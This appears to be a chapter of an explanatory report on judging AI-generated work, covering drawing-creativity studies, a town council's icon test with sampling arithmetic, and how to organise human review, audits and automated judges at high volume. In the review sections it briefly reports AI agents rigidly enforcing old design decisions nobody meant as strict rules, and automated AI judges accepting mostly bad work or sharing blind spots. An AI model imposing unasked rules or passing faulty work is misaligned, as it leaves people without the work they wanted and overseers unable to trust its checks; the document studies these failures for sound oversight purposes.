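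The agent has to use the shape in the most original drawing it can make. It adds black lines of a fixed thickness with tools for circles, polygons and other forms, and sees the canvas after every turn. It can erase its own lines but not the starting shape. When it decides the drawing is finished, it adds a title. Fourteen models completed each shape five times, producing 2,100 drawings. The researchers added 300 drawings that people had made for a similar earlier study.

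Crowdworkers answered two questions about each drawing:

1. "How creative is this drawing?", from 1 ("Not At All Creative") to 5 ("Very Creative"). The instructions told them to judge the idea and disregard the skill.
2. "Does this drawing show a recognizable object or scene?" The scale again ran from "not at all" (1) to "very" (5). The instructions explained that a drawing is recognisable "if you can tell what it depicts".

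Twelve people rated each drawing. They did not see the titles, and nobody told them that AI systems had made some of the drawings. In total, 1,254 people gave 72,000 ratings, including ratings of 600 drawings from follow-up experiments.

| Who made the drawings | Creativity | Recognisability |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.39 | 3.21 |
| All 14 AI models (average) | 2.96 | 2.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.95 | 4.14 |
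| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.55 | 3.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.45 | 2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.12 | 2.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.95 | 2.41 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 2.12 | 2.24 |

Eleven of the 14 models scored higher than people on creativity, but only four did on recognisability. The human drawings started from different shapes, which may explain part of either difference.

Drawings that scored well on one question tended to score well on the other. The correlation was 0.61 across all the AI-generated drawings and averaged 0.38 among drawings by the same model. One likely reason is that the idea is hard to judge if raters can't tell what the drawing shows. The same person also answered both questions, so a good general impression may have raised both scores.

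The ratings do not record what the raters thought they saw. Ten of the starting shapes were already outlines of objects, so an agent that added nothing to the outline of scissors could still get a high score for recognisability. Asking raters to name each drawing and comparing their answers with the agent's title would have been a stricter test, but many of the agents' titles were too vague for this. About one in ten contained a word such as "abstract" or "geometric", compared with fewer than one in a hundred titles by people.

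### Asking for a recognisable drawing

The main instructions specified only originality, so Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender tested whether GPT-5.6 Luna would draw more recognisably if told to. They had it complete all 30 shapes once under each of several instructions. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the human drawings averaged 0.53.

| Instruction | Recognisability |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.35 |
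| Adds that someone who has not seen the title should be able to say what the drawing shows | 0.52 |
| Adds the same requirement and an example, in which a circle becomes a clock face | 0.45 |
| Names the object to draw | 0.51 |

Adding two sentences to the brief closed nearly all of the gap in recognisability between Luna and people. Luna could already draw recognisable objects, but its drawings were less recognisable when the brief asked only for originality. This supports using written criteria, at least if the maker sees them before starting. The example seems to have weakened the effect, but with only 30 drawings per instruction, that could be chance.

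The researchers tested only one model in this way and do not report whether its creativity scores fell. They also do not report whether viewers would have correctly named the drawings of an assigned object, which a free-naming test could have shown.

### Recognising the object or the posture

A cat sketched without legs is still clearly a cat, but viewers cannot tell whether it is standing or lying down. *SketchRef* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for programs that turn photographs into sketches, measures how recognisable the object and its posture are separately. For the object, it uses CLIP, an AI model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to compare each sketch with a word such as "cat". For the posture, a program locates joints and other key points in the photograph and the sketch, then checks whether they are in the same places.

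These are the results for animals from three of the eight programs.

| Program | Object | Posture |
|---|---|---|
| Anime | 72.1 | 79.1 |
| CLIPasso | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| PhotoSketch | 71.4 | 26.6 |

The programs score almost the same on the first measure, but PhotoSketch loses much more of the posture than Anime does. This hardly matters for a map symbol, but a first-aid drawing of how to lay an unconscious person on their side would be useless if readers could tell only that it showed a person.

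The object scores may also be similar because the measure is insensitive. All eight programs scored between 68.2 and 72.6 for animals. CLIPasso came first, but it uses CLIP to guide its drawing, which gave it an advantage on a test that is scored with CLIP.

To check the posture measure, Lin and colleagues recruited 198 people from an online art community, 150 of whom had sketching experience. The participants looked at 555 sketches of human bodies, made by five programs from 111 photographs. They rated how well they could identify the posture in some sets, on a scale from 1 to 5, and ranked the sketches in other sets by simplicity. The rank correlation between the posture measure and people's ratings was 0.66, compared with 0.54 for the best older measure of image similarity. Nobody asked the participants what object they saw, so the study provides no evidence that the CLIP scores match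 human recognition.

The study also shows that recognisability conflicts with simplicity. When CLIPasso drew the same subjects with 8, 16, 32 and 64 strokes, recognisability scores rose with the number of strokes. A program could therefore score well by copying every detail of the photograph, which defeats the purpose of a sketch. SketchRef therefore also reports a result in which overly complex sketches score zero. To avoid a zero, the photograph must be more than one and a half times as complex as the sketch, judged by how well each image compresses. Under this rule, Anime's posture score for human bodies fell from 94.4 to 0, while CLIPasso's stayed at 88.4.

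Adding more lines does not always make a drawing more recognisable. In PainterBench, Claude Opus 5 used the most ink of any model, and its drawings with more added ink tended to be less recognisable (a correlation of −0.48). In one case it finished drawing a nesting bird early, then added rain for about 120 more turns until the rain crowded the bird. Unlike CLIPasso's extra strokes, which described the subject, much of Opus 5's ink went on the background.

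### A specification for one icon

This version of the council's brief also says who will look at the icon and how, with made-up numbers.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Subject | A bicycle |
| Audience | Adults who do not live in the town and have not seen the brief or another version of the icon |
| Display size | 8 millimetres high on a phone, on the map with its other symbols |
| Viewing time | Two seconds, after which the screen goes blank |
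| Question | "What did the symbol show?" |
| Accepted names | Bicycle, bike, cycle, push-bike, and the same words in other languages |
| Answers that do not count | Motorbike, wheels, glasses, or no answer |
| Number of viewers | Ten, each answering alone |
| Pass mark | At least eight accepted names |

Most of these items prevent a particular mistake. A designer who enlarges the icon on a desktop monitor can recognise details that merge on a phone. Someone with unlimited time can work out what an awkward drawing shows, but a visitor walking along will only glance at it. Viewers who have just named nine bicycles will probably call the tenth drawing a bicycle too, so each viewer should see only one version.

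The display size also limits complexity. The wheels of a bicycle drawn with every spoke will turn into grey discs at 8 millimetres. If that confuses viewers, the drawing will fail, even without a separate rule limiting the number of lines.

The council has to settle the accepted names before anyone sees the answers. Otherwise a designer who likes the icon may decide that "wheels" is close enough. Wrong answers are worth keeping because the maker can use them to decide what to change. If four viewers write "glasses", the frame needs to be clearer, but if they all give different wrong answers, the whole drawing may need rethinking.

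This specification largely answers the holistic reviewers' objection about unforeseen faults, because it describes how people should look at the icon without limiting what they can notice. It still gives supporters of written criteria a fixed rule that the maker can read in advance and another council can reuse.

Recognising the picture is only part of the goal. A visitor may recognise a bicycle but expect a hire shop rather than bicycle stands. The council could add a second question, such as "What would you expect to find there?", with its own accepted answers and pass mark. Only a trial with the real map would show whether visitors reach the stands.

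### How many viewers to ask

Suppose that a share *p* of all visitors would name the icon correctly, and that viewers answer independently. The chance that at least four of five name it is

*p*<sup>5</sup> + 5*p*<sup>4</sup>(1 − *p*).

For an icon that 90% of people recognise, this gives 0.590 + 0.328, or about 92%. The table compares that rule with larger panels that have the same 80% pass mark.

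| Share of people who recognise the icon | At least 4 of 5 | At least 8 of 10 | At least 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| 80% | 74% | 68% | 63% |
| 70% | 53% | 38% | 24% |
| 50% | 19% | 5% | 0.6% |

Using ten viewers instead of five hardly changes a good icon's chance of passing, but an icon that only half of people recognise passes 5% of the time instead of 19%. Suppose the council tests 40 good icons, which 90% of people recognise, and 60 bad ones, which 50% recognise. With five viewers, about 37 good icons and 11 bad ones pass, so 77% of the passing icons are good. With ten viewers, 92% are good.

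An icon near the pass mark is much harder to classify. If exactly 80% of people recognise an icon, it will fail about a third of tests with ten viewers. If eight out of ten viewers name an icon, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A council that needs to be confident that 80% of visitors will recognise an icon has to set a higher pass mark or ask far more people.

Repeated attempts weaken the test further. An AI system can easily draw ten different bicycles, and the council might use the first that passes. If only half of people recognise each one, the chance that at least one passes is 87% with the four-of-five rule and 43% with the eight-of-ten rule. Showing the chosen icon to ten new viewers solves most of this problem, since an icon that half of people recognise has only a 5% chance of passing the eight-of-ten rule.

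### Recognisable but ordinary

The most recognisable bicycle icon may well be the most ordinary one, drawn from the side with two equal wheels and a diamond-shaped frame. A bicycle seen from the front would be more original, but more visitors would hesitate over it. If the council always kept the icon that the most viewers named correctly, its drawing might end up nearly the same as every other town's.

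Boutin and colleagues measured a related conflict. They gave AI models one example of a handwritten symbol and had them produce new versions, then measured how often a classifier identified the versions correctly and how much the versions differed from each other. For one type of model, they varied how many examples of each symbol it saw together during training. As the number rose from 2 to 20, the classifier's accuracy rose from 53% to 96%, while the diversity score fell from 2.4 to 1.2.

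When the researchers changed another training setting, diversity kept falling, but recognisability rose at first and then fell, so making the symbols more alike eventually brought no benefit. Variety among copies of a letter is also a narrow form of originality. Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that the human drawings were themselves copies, so they do not show how creative people can be. The scores also depend on the network that analyses the images. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023), a follow-up with newer image generators, rescaled the diversity scores to compare results from different networks.

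PainterBench seems to show the opposite, because its more recognisable drawings got higher marks for creativity. Its agents could choose what to draw, so a perfectly clear picture could still contain a surprising idea. The council's brief fixes the subject, so originality can come only from how the bicycle is drawn. Recognisability and originality probably conflict more when the brief fixes the subject, though no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of brief.

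In *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, Ritchie (2007) gives each piece of work separate scores for quality and for typicality, which is how far it is an example of the intended kind of thing. Human judges normally give both scores. For example, the judges of one joke-writing program answered both "is this item a joke?" and "how funny is this item?" Ritchie puts typicality first because computer programs often failed to produce a joke or a poem. He treats work that is untypical but good as a more advanced achievement.

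An object can be recognisable without being typical. Most adults can name a penny-farthing, even though its huge front wheel makes it an untypical bicycle. A council that cared about originality would want this kind of icon.

Ritchie turns these ideas into 18 criteria, several of which count untypical work of high quality. Suppose a system produces 100 icons, of which 40 are untypical, 26 are good and 6 are both. Those six are 6% of all the icons, which is a measure of how much original, usable work the system produces. They are also 23% of the good icons and 15% of the untypical ones, and the 15% is a measure of how often the system's departures from the norm succeed.

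Another criterion is the share of the output that does not repeat the examples that guided the program. Ritchie admits that these examples may be hard to identify when the designer drew on many sources, and the problem is much worse with a modern image generator's training data. He also gives no general rule for separating typical from untypical work, and says such thresholds are not easy to define.

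### A minimum or a weighted score

A council that wants an icon to be both recognisable and original can set a minimum score for recognisability or add the scores for the two qualities. The choice can change which icon wins, as in these invented scores out of 100.

| | Ordinary side view | Drawn in a single line | Abstract wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers who name it | 98 | 86 | 40 |
| Originality | 30 | 60 | 100 |
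| Score with equal weights | 64 | 73 | 70 |
| Score with 60% of the weight on originality | 57 | 70 | 76 |
| Originality, if at least 80% of viewers name it | 30 | 60 | Rejected |

With equal weights, the abstract wheel scores higher than the ordinary bicycle, and with slightly more weight on originality it comes first overall, although most visitors would not know what it is. A minimum for recognisability, like the blockers in a rubric, rules it out whatever the weights. But a minimum alone does not distinguish between 81% and 98%. The council could use the minimum to reject icons and then choose the most original of the rest, or the clearest if a mistake would be serious.

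Weighted scores make more sense when no viewer has to identify anything. Artiles, Yakura and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alien Sampler*, used one in a system that picks combinations of ideas for AI-generated art. It ranks 256 candidate combinations by how well the ideas fit together in one artwork and by how typical they are of a single artist's work. If *C* and *T* are the two ranks, with 1 for the most coherent and the most typical, the score is

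0.15 × (256 − *C*) − 0.85 × (256 − *T*).

The weighted score favours unusual combinations. One that ranks 1st for coherence and 100th for typicality scores −94.4, and loses to one that ranks 200th for coherence and 250th for typicality, which scores 3.3. The candidates come from a model that already favours coherent combinations, which gives some protection against incoherence before the score is applied. In blind comparisons, people found the resulting images significantly more harmonious than those based on ideas chosen by GPT-4o or at random.

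### Expert agreement without a definition

The psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed in 1982 that researchers could measure creativity without written criteria. In her consensual assessment technique, experts in a field independently judge a set of works without being given a definition of creativity. A work counts as creative to the extent that they agree it is. Jeffries (2012) explains in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* that the judges may not know why a work is creative, and that their agreement is enough.

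Amabile's technique was new in that it assesses the work rather than the person who made it. When she began studying creativity in the mid-1970s, she recalls in *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*, the best-known research examined the psychology of famous architects, writers and mathematicians. Her technique also offers a serious argument against the council's specification, because an experienced designer may see that an icon is witty or elegant, which no list of accepted names can capture.

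The technique depends on experts agreeing, so Amabile spent about five years testing whether they do. It is now widely accepted among creativity researchers, and Cseh and Jeffries acknowledge its reputation as a "gold standard" in their critical review, *A scattered CAT*. Design researchers were slower to adopt it, and in 2012 Jeffries was still asking why they had not used it more.

PainterBench used a looser version, in which ordinary crowdworkers judged creativity by their own standards. Individual raters agreed only weakly on the new drawings, but they agreed more about recognisability, the more specific question (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40), than about creativity (0.25). In the earlier study that supplied the human drawings, alpha for creativity was 0.40. People seem to agree less about creativity when AI systems did most of the drawing, although the raters also differed between the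 studies.

Averaging makes up for much of the disagreement. If the correlation between two raters is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.25 and 12 raters, this gives a reliability of 0.80, the same as the researchers measured. A second group of 12 similar people would therefore put the drawings in much the same order. This is good enough for comparing AI models, but a client who asks only one person whether a drawing is creative will learn little.

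Agreement also doesn't show that raters are responding to creativity. In PainterBench, drawings with more ink got higher creativity scores, with a correlation of 0.40, although the raters were supposed to judge only the idea. The extra ink may have helped express better ideas, or the raters may just have been impressed by busy drawings. Scores from AuDrA, an automated scorer trained on ratings of human drawings, tracked the amount of ink much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.69 on human drawings and 0.86 on AI-generated ones. The researchers therefore decided against using it to measure creativity.

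Judges who see one work at a time can also miss repetition. GPT-5.6 Luna used the word "cosmic" in the titles of 92 of its 150 drawings, and GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest creativity score, drew a snail 36 times. Each snail may have looked original to someone who had not seen the others. In the study by Artiles and colleagues, people found no significant difference in originality between images based on GPT-4o's ideas and those based on art students' ideas. Yet 59% of the ideas GPT-4o chose also turned up in its other runs, far more than for the students. These judges were not necessarily experts, but an expert who saw the same few images could not have noticed the repetition either.

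Expert consensus also doesn't establish where to set a pass mark. Experts may agree on which of ten icons is the most creative even if visitors can't identify any of them. The council could let designers choose the winner by their own standards, but only from icons that at least eight of ten visitors have identified.

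## How review is organised at high volume

The council can find ten viewers for a bicycle icon, but it couldn't find ten for each of the thousand pieces of work that AI systems can easily produce in a week. An organisation with this much work has to decide which pieces people will review and for how long, and it needs a way to find out what the reviewers missed.

### One company's attempt to double its output

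*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of changes they merged each month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

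More developers were also submitting changes, so the total grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, which roughly doubled the load on each one. The company expanded AI review from about 19% of changes to 84%. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 changes.

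| What people did with the change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

The usual measures of quality hardly moved. The share of changes that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weak evidence of how well people reviewed. Lenient reviewers would keep the merge rate high even if the code got worse. The reversal rate misses undetected bugs and code that is hard to maintain, because it counts only faults that somebody notices and fixes by undoing the whole change.

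The researchers also looked for repairs and found that, in the week after merging an AI-written change, contributors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they were probably just busier. Measuring review quality directly would require reviewing a random sample of merged changes again.

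Waiting times also looked better than they were. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of all changes took more than about 66 hours, and this figure then fell because the company let more changes bypass the review queue. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth still took more than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise in volume.

### What reviewers say about the load

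For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". In the survey, 56% of respondents said keeping up with reviews had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, while 22% said it had become easier. 47% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to more often than before, and 19% said this happened less often.

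Developers who used AI to help them review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to try such tools. Only 9% of the people invited took part in the survey, so the percentages may not represent the whole company.

Tate and Yang describe the same problem outside programming in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, an article published by Victoria University of Wellington that draws on an industry panel and conversations with organisations. A person with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, but an expert then needs hours to check and correct it. They roughly estimate that the author of a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now swapped.

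Some reviewers cope by approving doubtful work. Others burn out, and Tate and Yang warn that if those reviewers resign, their replacements may be junior employees who trust AI-generated text more readily. The article gives no figures for how often this happens.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose the town council uses an AI system to draft replies to residents' letters. Five employees each spend 30 hours a week reviewing the drafts. At 15 minutes per draft, they can review 600 a week, which is enough for the 500 that arrive. The council then extends the system to more departments, and 1,000 drafts arrive each week.

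If the reviewers keep spending 15 minutes on each draft, the backlog grows by 400 drafts a week. After four weeks, 1,600 drafts are waiting, and a new one takes more than two and a half weeks to reach a reviewer. After ten weeks, the wait is nearly seven weeks. The reviewers could keep up by spending nine minutes on each draft, but they would miss more.

The council could also send 400 drafts without review. Suppose a fifth of all drafts are bad and a full review catches 80% of those. When there were 500 drafts, all fully reviewed, 100 were bad and 20 of those reached residents. With 1,000 drafts, the 400 unreviewed ones include 80 bad drafts, and reviewers miss 24 of the 120 bad drafts among the other 600. Residents then receive 104 bad letters, about five times as many as before, from twice as many drafts.

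### Five stages of review

The same 150 hours go further if the council gives some drafts less attention than others. This made-up schedule has five stages.

| Stage | Drafts | Time per draft | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated screening | 1,000 | – | – | Rejects 100 |
| Short human look | 900 | 2 minutes | 30 | Rejects 50, accepts 470 routine replies |
| Full review | 380 | 15 minutes | 95 | Accepts or rejects each draft |
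| Second opinion | 40 | 15 minutes | 10 | Settles disputes |
| Audit | 60 | 15 minutes | 15 | Estimates the errors of the other stages |
| **Total** | | | **150** | |

Of the 200 bad drafts, suppose that screening stops 80 and the short look stops 45. Another 15 slip through as routine replies, and the remaining 60 get a full review, which misses 12. Then 27 bad letters go out instead of 104, even before any second opinions. This advantage depends on the short look finding most of the bad drafts it sees or passing them on for full review, and the council needs an audit to know whether it does.

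Automated screening can find a missing address, a wrong reference number or a reply in the wrong language, but it can't reliably detect a reply that doesn't answer the letter. An automated judge could be used to check for this, but when the Center for AI Safety used one, most of the work it accepted from the newer systems was bad. Drafts that a judge approves should therefore still go through the human stages.

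The people who request the work can also check it before submitting it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 27% of respondents put this among the two most helpful changes to how their organisation reviewed code, more than chose any other option. The researchers recorded reviewers' opinions and did not measure whether these checks reduced faults.

During the short look, the reviewer searches for a reason to reject the draft, such as that it answers a different question or offers a service that doesn't exist. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners what would persuade them to spend time on an AI-written change. The respondents wanted a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence of testing beyond the automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. They did not reject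 changes just because AI had written them.

A reviewer can look for most of these signs in a couple of minutes, but a well-presented change can still be wrong. Newman and colleagues interviewed a developer who described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke something in the way people nearly always view their mail. The team noticed the new problem only after accepting the fix.

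A full review is more likely to find such faults if the reviewer knows the subject. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), familiarity with the code is among the strongest predictors of how many defects a reviewer finds. The council should send housing letters to a housing officer, but not so many that one officer builds up a backlog. Even an expert will miss a fault that depends on information they don't have, such as a promise someone made to the resident by telephone.

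When only one person reads each draft, no other reviewer can disagree, so the council needs set triggers for a second opinion. It could ask for one when a reviewer is unsure, when a department contests a rejection, or when an automated judge and the reviewer reach opposite verdicts. The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first verdict, to avoid being swayed by it. A second opinion can correct one person's mistake, but it doesn't help if every reviewer relies on the same out-of-date rule, because they won't disagree.

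For the audit, someone who has not seen the drafts before reviews a random sample without knowing which were accepted. This reviewer can find false passes among the accepted drafts and false fails among the rejected ones. About 200 of the 1,000 drafts end up rejected, so a random sample of 60 would include only about 12 of them. The council can instead draw 30 at random from each group. If screening and the short look rejected 25 good drafts, about four of these would be in the sample of 30 rejected drafts.

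These wrong rejections are easy to overlook. The survey's question about organisations and workflows lists 14 measures, which include measuring code quality but not auditing rejected work. A faulty screening rule can keep rejecting good drafts until somebody checks the rejected work.

### Using the findings

Suppose the audit finds several letters that quote last year's fee for a parking permit. Correcting those letters helps only the people who received them. If the brief didn't say which fees apply, the council should add the current price list to it. An automated check can then compare every fee in a draft with that list. If the reviewers had the list and still missed the error, they need a reminder to use it.

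Without this step, the same fault keeps coming back. An interviewee told Newman and colleagues about blocking a change and receiving a very similar one a month later, because the AI system had no information about the earlier decision. Among respondents to a question about AI review, about a quarter had added people's feedback to the AI reviewer's instructions or seen others do so. Some teams also give these instructions to the AI system that writes the code, so that it can avoid the fault.

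New rules can also reject correct work. Another interviewee described AI agents that rigidly followed old design decisions that nobody had meant as strict rules. In the council's case, the fee check would reject a correct letter about a refund for last year's permit. Running each new check on drafts that reviewers have already accepted would expose these errors before the check blocks anything.

### Sharing work among many raters

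Creative work may need many opinions on each piece, but no rater can look at everything. Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, wanted 30 ratings for each of 1,000 drawings. They created 250 different sets of 120 drawings, which gives exactly the right number:

1,000 × 30 = 250 × 120.

The researchers recruited 255 people and gave each person one set of drawings in random order, without saying who or what had made the drawings. Each person rated every drawing in their set from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including originality and vividness.

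The drawings came from artists, other people, an image generator given people's ideas, and an image generator working without them. Every set included all four sources, so a harsh rater lowered the scores of all four. The sets also overlapped, which makes it possible to compare raters on the same drawings. Two random sets of 120 from 1,000 drawings have about 14 in common (120 × 120 / 1,000). With ten separate batches of 100 drawings, each with its own 30 raters, it would be harder to tell whether a low-scoring batch had weak drawings or harsh raters.

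The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate every drawing 30 times. People rated the human drawings clearly more creative than the AI-generated ones, but GPT-4o's scores for the two groups did not differ significantly, so 30 ratings from one model are a poor substitute for ratings from 30 people.

The council could share out its map symbols in a similar way. If it has three versions of each of 20 symbols and wants ten people to name each version, it needs 600 answers. Thirty viewers are enough if each sees only one version of each symbol. Ordinary accept-or-reject decisions don't need 30 opinions on each piece, but some overlap between reviewers is still useful for checking whether they apply the same standard. The council can also add planted items to each set.

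### What a sample without faults shows

If a share *p* of the work is faulty, the probability that *n* randomly chosen pieces are all sound is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gave the Remote Labor Index's 5.8% limit on wrong rejections, and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the fault rate for a sample of any size:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For large samples the bound is about 3/*n*.

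| Pieces checked, with no faults found | Upper bound on the fault rate | Chance of finding no faults if 1 piece in 1,000 is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Batch size matters little unless the sample is a large part of the batch. With a sample of 300 letters, the council can estimate the fault rate about as precisely for a batch of 10,000 as for one of 100,000. A single fault among the 300 would raise the upper bound on the fault rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

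The council audits 30 accepted letters a week. If one week's sample has no faults, the upper bound on the fault rate is 9.5%. Ten such weeks, or 300 letters, lower the bound to 1.0%, but only if the AI system, the brief and the mix of letters stay the same. If the model changes, the council has to start counting again.

The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every fault in the work they review. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles, so finding no faults in 300 letters would rule out only rates above about 2%.

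### Rare faults that do serious harm

A fault rate counts a misspelt street name and a dangerous reply equally. Suppose one letter in 2,000 reports a possible gas leak and gets a reply offering an appointment next month. At 1,000 letters a week, that happens about 26 times a year. A random sample of 300 letters would contain no such reply 86% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the council would need to check about 6,000 letters, which is six weeks of correspondence.

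In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) show that a small sample of answers can give an accurate fault rate while missing many of the prompts that cause faults. They gave 5,694 test prompts to two small language models and used an automated judge to look for unsafe answers. With five answers per prompt, 7.50% of the answers from one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, were unsafe. With 150 answers per prompt, the rate was 7.54%, but the number of prompts known to produce an unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

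### Choosing work by risk

The council can handle gas leaks better by deciding in advance which letters are dangerous to get wrong. Perhaps 30 letters a week mention gas, smoke or electric shocks. Reviewers can fully review all 30 replies before they go out, which takes 7.5 hours. That should stop most dangerous replies to those letters, but it would miss a resident who writes about "a funny smell in the kitchen" without mentioning gas.

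Broadwater and Broadwater tested a more general method. They took the prompts that had produced no unsafe answers in the first five attempts and trained a program to predict which would produce one later, based on their wording and on the results for other prompts. The 10% that it ranked as riskiest contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Google's Gemma 3n E4B, compared with the 10% expected from a random selection of the same size.

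A simpler rule, choosing prompts similar to those that had already failed, worked nearly as well. Choosing the longest prompts did better than chance on Gemma but worse than chance on Qwen, so even a plausible rule needs testing. The experiment used prompts instead of finished work, and the automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of answers. Even with the best of these rankings, about three quarters of the failures were outside the chosen tenth of prompts.

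Old signs of risk may also become unreliable. Code reviewers used to spend less time on changes from colleagues who usually wrote good code. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that every change now needs the scrutiny an intern's work would get, because it's unclear how much of it the colleague wrote. The researchers add that directing reviewers towards particular risks can make them worse at finding other faults.

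Reviewers can't tell how common faults are overall from work chosen for its high risk. In the Qwen experiment, 40.8% of the prompts in the riskiest tenth later failed, compared with 16.0% of all those that had looked safe. The council therefore has to keep the results for its high-risk letters separate from those of the random audit.

### Choosing work by disagreement

People can also review the pieces on which two automated judges disagree. This method doesn't require a list of dangers, and it picks out borderline cases, but it fails when both judges make the same mistake. If each judge caught 70 of 100 bad letters and their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on 42 of the letters and both miss nine. With a correlation of 0.21, the average that Hossain and colleagues found between the errors of AI judges, they would disagree on about 33 and both miss about 13, which would then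 look like the safest letters in the batch.

AI reviewers of scientific papers tend to notice the same things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of comparisons, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for an AI reviewer and a human. Shared criticisms don't prove shared blind spots, but they suggest that the council would learn more by comparing a judge's verdicts with a person's than with those of a similar judge.

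No published study appears to have compared random, risk-based and disagreement-based selection on the same finished work. The three methods miss different faults, but all of them could miss the reply that offers an appointment next month in response to the letter about the funny smell. The letter isn't on the council's list, two judges may both approve the reply, and the random audit has only about a 4% chance of including it. The council is more likely to hear about the mistake from the resident, so it should record which draft each complaint concerns and which stages accepted it.
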